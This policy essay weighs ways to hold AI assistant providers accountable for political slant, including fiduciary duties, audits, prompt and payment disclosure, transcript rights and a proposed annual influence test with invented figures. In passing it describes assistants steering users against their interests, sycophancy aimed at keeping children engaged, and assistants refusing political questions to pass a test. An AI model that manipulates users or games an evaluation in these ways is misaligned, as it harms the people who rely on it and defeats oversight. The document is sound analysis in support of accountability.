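To hold a provider accountable for the slight slant in its assistant's answers about road charges, outsiders would need a standard for a fair answer, information about what the assistant does, the power to question the provider, and some consequence if the provider's explanation is poor. Each proposal provides only some of these.

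### A duty of loyalty to the user

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are *fiduciaries*. Their clients depend on their judgement and can't easily check it, so the law requires fiduciaries to put their clients' interests before their own. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed treating online companies in a similar way. Haupt (2020) explains in *Platforms as Trustees* that Balkin's "information fiduciary" takes on special duties regarding the information it learns through its relationship with someone.

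In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) extends fiduciary duties to AI assistants. Most current laws require finding an injured user, but the duty of loyalty would not. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from breaks her duty even if the venture succeeds. By the same reasoning, a provider would break its duty if its interest in keeping people talking shaped the assistant's answers to their detriment, even if nobody could prove any harm.

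The duties Lange proposes arise when a provider designs an assistant to seem to act for the user and invites the user to rely on it. A general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would qualify. The provider would have to eliminate a conflict of interest if it could, neutralise it if it couldn't, for example by separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who shape answers, and stop the conflicted activity if that failed too. Lange admits that neutralising a conflict is harder here than in finance. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a measure of engagement can be part of what a company trains its model to maximise.

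The best-known critique of Balkin's idea is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* by Khan and Pozen (2019). They wrote about Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders and whose paying customers are advertisers. They argue that such a company has little reason to put users first, that most users don't understand the arrangement well enough to consent to it, and that the fiduciary label could distract legislators from the company's market power. They also point out that Facebook provides a communications network, not the individual judgement of a doctor or lawyer.

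That last objection is weak when applied to assistants, because they do give individual advice. The objection about advertisers is weaker for paying subscribers but still applies to plans with ads. Directors already obey pollution limits that cost shareholders money, so a duty can conflict with profit and still be legally possible, though the conflict gives the company a reason to evade a vague duty. Lange responds to the critique by limiting the duties to extended use of assistants and presenting them as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but a legislature could still pass a loyalty law and consider the problem solved.

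The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), which went to a Senate committee in May, includes a version of such a duty, called a "duty of loyalty in influence". It would bar providers from designing chatbots to influence users towards results that are against the users' best interests. This suits the case of the assistant that pushes a poor fund on widows, but it suits the road charge badly, because a daily driver may lose from the charge while a bus passenger gains, and both may vote for what they think is best for the city. The duty also fits an accidental lean badly, because there is no conflict of interest.

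Lange's duty of care goes further and would require providers to look for harm that is visible only across many users. A provider that failed to look for a pattern it could have found would be in breach. OpenAI might then have to measure the lean, but someone would still have to decide whether a 2-point shift in political opinion counts as harm.

### Audits with access to instructions and records

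Independent audits would provide the information needed for accountability and give someone outside the company the right to ask for it. To find out why an assistant's answers lean one way, an auditor needs the provider's internal documents, including dated copies of the assistant's instructions, and a way to query conversation logs. Companies object that this access exposes trade secrets and defences against misuse. Financial auditors see equally sensitive material under a duty of confidentiality, so the objection is mainly a reason to restrict what auditors publish.

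California has already adopted a form of outside accountability to protect children. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which regulates companion chatbots. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Eichen and Leong note in *Adam's Law* (2026) that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Operators must also assess risks to children every year and undergo an independent audit, whose report stays confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

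According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the July version of the bill prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, meaning replies that validate what a child wants in order to keep the child engaged, to an extent likely to impair the child's decisions. Unlike most legal standards for influence, this one requires neither a false claim nor a sale. The attorney general had until January 2028 to write the audit rules, and audits would begin 180 days later, so the first might not start until mid-2028. An intentional violation could cost up to $15,000 per child.

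Under that version, the attorney general could show audit reports to prosecutors, other agencies and researchers who agreed to keep them confidential, but parents would not see them. Business groups wanted a parallel bill, AB 2023, to restrict access at least as much. In a letter from a coalition it led, CalChamber (2026) welcomed the removal of a provision that would have let the attorney general share reports with child-safety groups.

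Confidentiality may make companies more cooperative, but it weakens the audit. Kun describes a seven-stage model of auditing by Victor Ojewale and colleagues. The last two stages are explaining the results to a broad audience and pressing for change. A confidential report can lead to a lawsuit but not to public pressure. A reasonable compromise is to publish the findings and keep the technical evidence confidential, much as European platforms do when they release redacted audits under the Digital Services Act.

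Audits also cost small companies proportionally more. American Innovators Network, a group that speaks for startups, raised this objection to the California bill. North Carolina's loyalty duties would apply to a chatbot with as few as 5,000 monthly users. A threshold of several million users would only slightly weaken rules on political influence, since a tiny assistant can't do much to sway a national vote. The threshold for financial advice should be lower, because even a tiny assistant can ruin someone's pension.

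### Protection for researchers

Independent researchers can choose their own questions, unlike auditors, who are limited to their mandate. But providers can close researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking the terms of use. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with data volunteers had donated. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies offer a *safe harbour* by promising not to suspend or sue people who do research in good faith. A law could make that promise binding.

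Companies worry that someone seeking weapons advice will claim to be a researcher. This is a serious problem for studies that try to break an assistant's safeguards, but research on influence mostly involves ordinary questions about taxes, pensions and products. A law could protect influence research first, if researchers register their plans and get participants' consent.

### Publishing prompts and payments

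If providers had to publish their system prompts, anyone could see when a line was added telling an assistant to favour one side. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions may violate a duty of loyalty if they conflict with what the user asked for. Anthropic has published the main prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, which suggests that a company can do so without serious harm to its business.

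But a company could publish one prompt and use another, or train the slant into the model instead. Providers could deposit a dated copy of every version of the prompt with an auditor, who would check that the published text matched the one in use. Training would remain hidden, but publication would still expose changes to the prompt, which are the easiest way to alter every conversation overnight and the reason Grok came to talk about South Africa.

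When an assistant recommends products, the payments its provider receives matter as much as its prompts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) mentions a shopping service, Daydream, that receives a 20% commission on sales. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes that assistants disclose such conflicts of interest in the conversation. For example, if an assistant's provider had taken money from payday lenders, the assistant would disclose this to a user who asked about business loans. Grok would disclose who owns it when asked about Elon Musk.

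The book experiment suggests that disclosure won't protect users much, because a "Sponsored" label and a warning had no clear effect on participants' choices. A public register of payments would be more useful to rivals, reporters and regulators, who could compare an assistant's recommendations with the list of companies that pay for them.

### A right to take one's own transcripts

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposes a model law for American states. It would let users download every chat log a provider has kept, in a form that people and software can read, and would forbid the provider from retaliating. Americans could then donate their conversations, as Europeans already do under the GDPR. To be useful to an auditor, each file should also record the model version, the instructions in force and any paid content.

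Besides the problems of unrepresentative donors and other people's secrets, privacy rules can destroy evidence. Under the July version of Adam's Law, the operator would by default delete children's chats from its systems within 48 hours. That protects a child from data brokers, but it could leave the parents of a harmed child with nothing to show a court. Saving a copy on the family's device would protect the child's data and preserve the evidence, although a teenager may not want a parent to have it.

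### Free speech and a government's own slant

If courts treat an assistant's answers as protected speech, an American official could not order OpenAI to make them more balanced. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said the government may not interfere with private speech to improve the balance of views. Even requiring companies to report on their practices is legally risky. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought these reports forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

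A law requiring OpenAI to describe its own political bias might fail for the same reason. A requirement to let outsiders measure opinion shifts and to publish the numbers looks more like the factual disclosures that courts accept in commerce, but no court has settled this. Balkin hoped that the fiduciary label would help privacy laws survive First Amendment challenges, but Khan and Pozen think it probably would not.

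The political danger is at least as serious. President Donald Trump's July 2025 order on federal AI purchases, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so its definition of neutrality takes a side in a political dispute. The same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, invoked consumer-protection law to demand explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He objected that some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, which was plainly an opinion.

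The federal order's implementation was milder than its title suggests. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's requirements for truthfulness and neutrality into contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as model descriptions and acceptable-use policies. It did not issue a list of correct political answers. Still, a company may find it easier to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government, so a purchasing rule can affect what ordinary users read.

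These cases are a strong argument against letting officials decide what balance means, but a much weaker one against measurement. Officials can already accuse a chatbot of bias based on one screenshot, and a public test with published methods would make false accusations easier to rebut. However, a hostile politician could also use the test's results to make an attack look credible. No design removes that risk, but a law can reduce it by barring officials from choosing the topics and from penalizing the views an assistant expresses.

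### Privacy

Giving auditors access to conversations creates another place from which the conversations can leak. People who know that a stranger may read their chats may also stop asking about debt or an abortion, which would harm them even if nothing leaked. Lange acknowledges that a duty to detect hidden harm requires the provider to observe its users more closely, which gives the provider more power over them. Police could also ask auditors for their copies of the chats. Winters and colleagues would require any government body to get a wiretap warrant before obtaining chat logs from a provider. An audit law would need to give auditors' files the same protection.

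Reading private chats is also an inefficient way to find rare problems, because thousands of users may lose some privacy before an auditor finds a single case. A trial with volunteers exposes only people who have agreed to it, and reading the assistant's instructions exposes no users.

Auditors should start with instructions, contracts, scripted questions and volunteers. If these point to a problem that only real conversations can confirm, they could run a query inside the provider's systems and take away only the counts. This sequence would miss some harms, especially those that develop over months with vulnerable people, though donated transcripts would catch a few of them.

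### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Companies that pay their auditors can replace a strict one with a lenient one. The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded a limit on particles in smoke, but 59% actually did.

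The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the plants, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The objection therefore holds for ordinary commercial auditing, but there is a known way to fix the problem.

Pollution is easier to recheck than an AI assistant's influence, because a second inspector can test the same chimney. Researchers can at least repeat a trial with new participants. Finding independent experts is harder, because many people who understand these models have worked for the companies or hope to. Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial tie to the provider and the authority to publish what they find. According to the California Legislature, the state's attorney general must set standards for auditors' independence.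 If those standards let a company choose and pay its auditor, the auditor will probably favor the company, as pollution auditors did in Gujarat.

### Leaving it to users and competitors

Outside accountability may be unnecessary, because users can learn when to trust an assistant and can switch to a better one. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, describe how officials and political staff could check a chatbot's influence themselves. One named person would take responsibility, ask the question again from other perspectives, and record what they accepted. A colleague would then review the record.

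In their example about traffic, a chatbot first recommends congestion pricing as the most efficient policy, then recommends public transport when the prompt mentions low-income commuters. Asking again in different words takes a minute and can show that an answer depends on wording, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that stays the same every time. A resident deciding how to vote also has no colleague to review the record.

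Competition is an uncertain remedy because many users prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Better calibration, meaning trust that matches how often the assistant is right, would reduce factual mistakes. It would help less when an answer is accurate but gives more space to one side.

The case for relying on users to guard against slanted answers would be much stronger if feedback helped them resist slant. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of regular users monthly feedback on their assistant's accuracy and balance, then having everyone read a slightly slanted answer. If the feedback removed most of the answer's effect on opinions without making people reject good advice, outside audits would matter less. The case would also be stronger if volunteers noticed a planted slant within a few weeks, or if users left an assistant after a newspaper exposed its slant. The existing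 evidence is discouraging, but most of it comes from single sessions in which people had little at stake. Companies can compete on how balanced their assistants are only if somebody publishes comparisons, so relying on users also requires outside testing, even if no law compels it.

### An annual influence test

Suppose a law requires a yearly test of every assistant with more than 5 million users in the country. An independent board hires universities to run the tests. Providers pay into a common fund and have no say in who tests them.

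The board asks every party in the legislature to nominate policy questions, keeps those where public support is between 30% and 70%, and draws 12 at random. The questions stay secret until the test is over. The board leaves out questions with a settled factual answer, because an assistant should change the mind of someone who thinks vaccines cause autism.

For each question, the universities randomly assign consenting adults to one of several groups. One group chats about something unrelated. Another reads a brief, half of it written by supporters of the policy and half by opponents. People in each remaining group ask one of the assistants whatever they like about the policy, using ordinary accounts that the provider can't recognise as part of the study. Everyone rates the policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and again a month later.

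| Group | Average shift towards the road charge, in percentage points (invented) |
|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | 0.2 |
| Two-sided brief | 1.5 |
| Assistant A | 1.9 |
| Assistant B | 4.3 |

Assistant B moved people 4.1 points more than an unrelated conversation did. The brief moved them 1.3 points, so simply learning about the charge seems to make it more popular. That leaves a 2.8-point difference between Assistant B and the brief to explain. The difference between Assistant A and the brief is only 0.4 points.

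To detect a difference of 2 points reliably, the test needs about 880 people per group. With five assistants and two comparison groups that all of them share, that comes to

7 groups × 12 questions × 880 people = 73,920 people

At an assumed $15 each, participants would cost about $1.1 million a year, which five large companies could easily afford.

With 12 questions and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a perfectly balanced assistant has a 46% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). The universities therefore repeat the test for any suspicious result with twice as many new participants, and confirm a lean only if it reappears in the same direction. This cuts the risk of a false accusation to about 1.5% per assistant per year, and they would still confirm a real 2-point lean nearly 80% of the time.

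The board publishes every result, including null ones, along with the questions, the briefs and the uncertainty around each figure, but it doesn't publish the conversations. It reports supporters and opponents of each policy separately, because an assistant that pushed the two groups further apart could have an average shift of zero.

Once a lean is confirmed, the provider has 60 days to explain itself in public, and an auditor gets access to the relevant instructions, rating guidance and contracts. If the auditor finds a hidden sponsor or a false public promise, the case goes to a regulator under existing law. If the lean is accidental, the provider decides whether to correct it and publishes its reasons. The law imposes fines only for refusing the test, treating test accounts differently, or withholding records. Kun notes that, for the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, the only penalties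 that belong to accountability are those for failing to answer. That narrow view has a practical advantage here, because no official decides what an assistant should say about road charges.

Providers could easily pass the test by making their assistants refuse political questions. The board should therefore publish refusal rates too, but some companies would probably still choose to have their assistants refuse, and users would lose a useful source of information. If a pilot showed that refusals rose sharply, the test might do more harm than a 2-point lean.

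People will also argue over the brief, since one side may write better than the other. Using several briefs by different pairs of authors would make the comparison depend less on any one writer. An annual test could also miss a change made a week before an election, so the board should keep two questions back for an unannounced test. New accounts have no history, so some volunteers could use their own accounts instead, which would show how an assistant treats people who have used it for a year. But a test of this size would almost certainly miss a lean that affected only recently widowed users.
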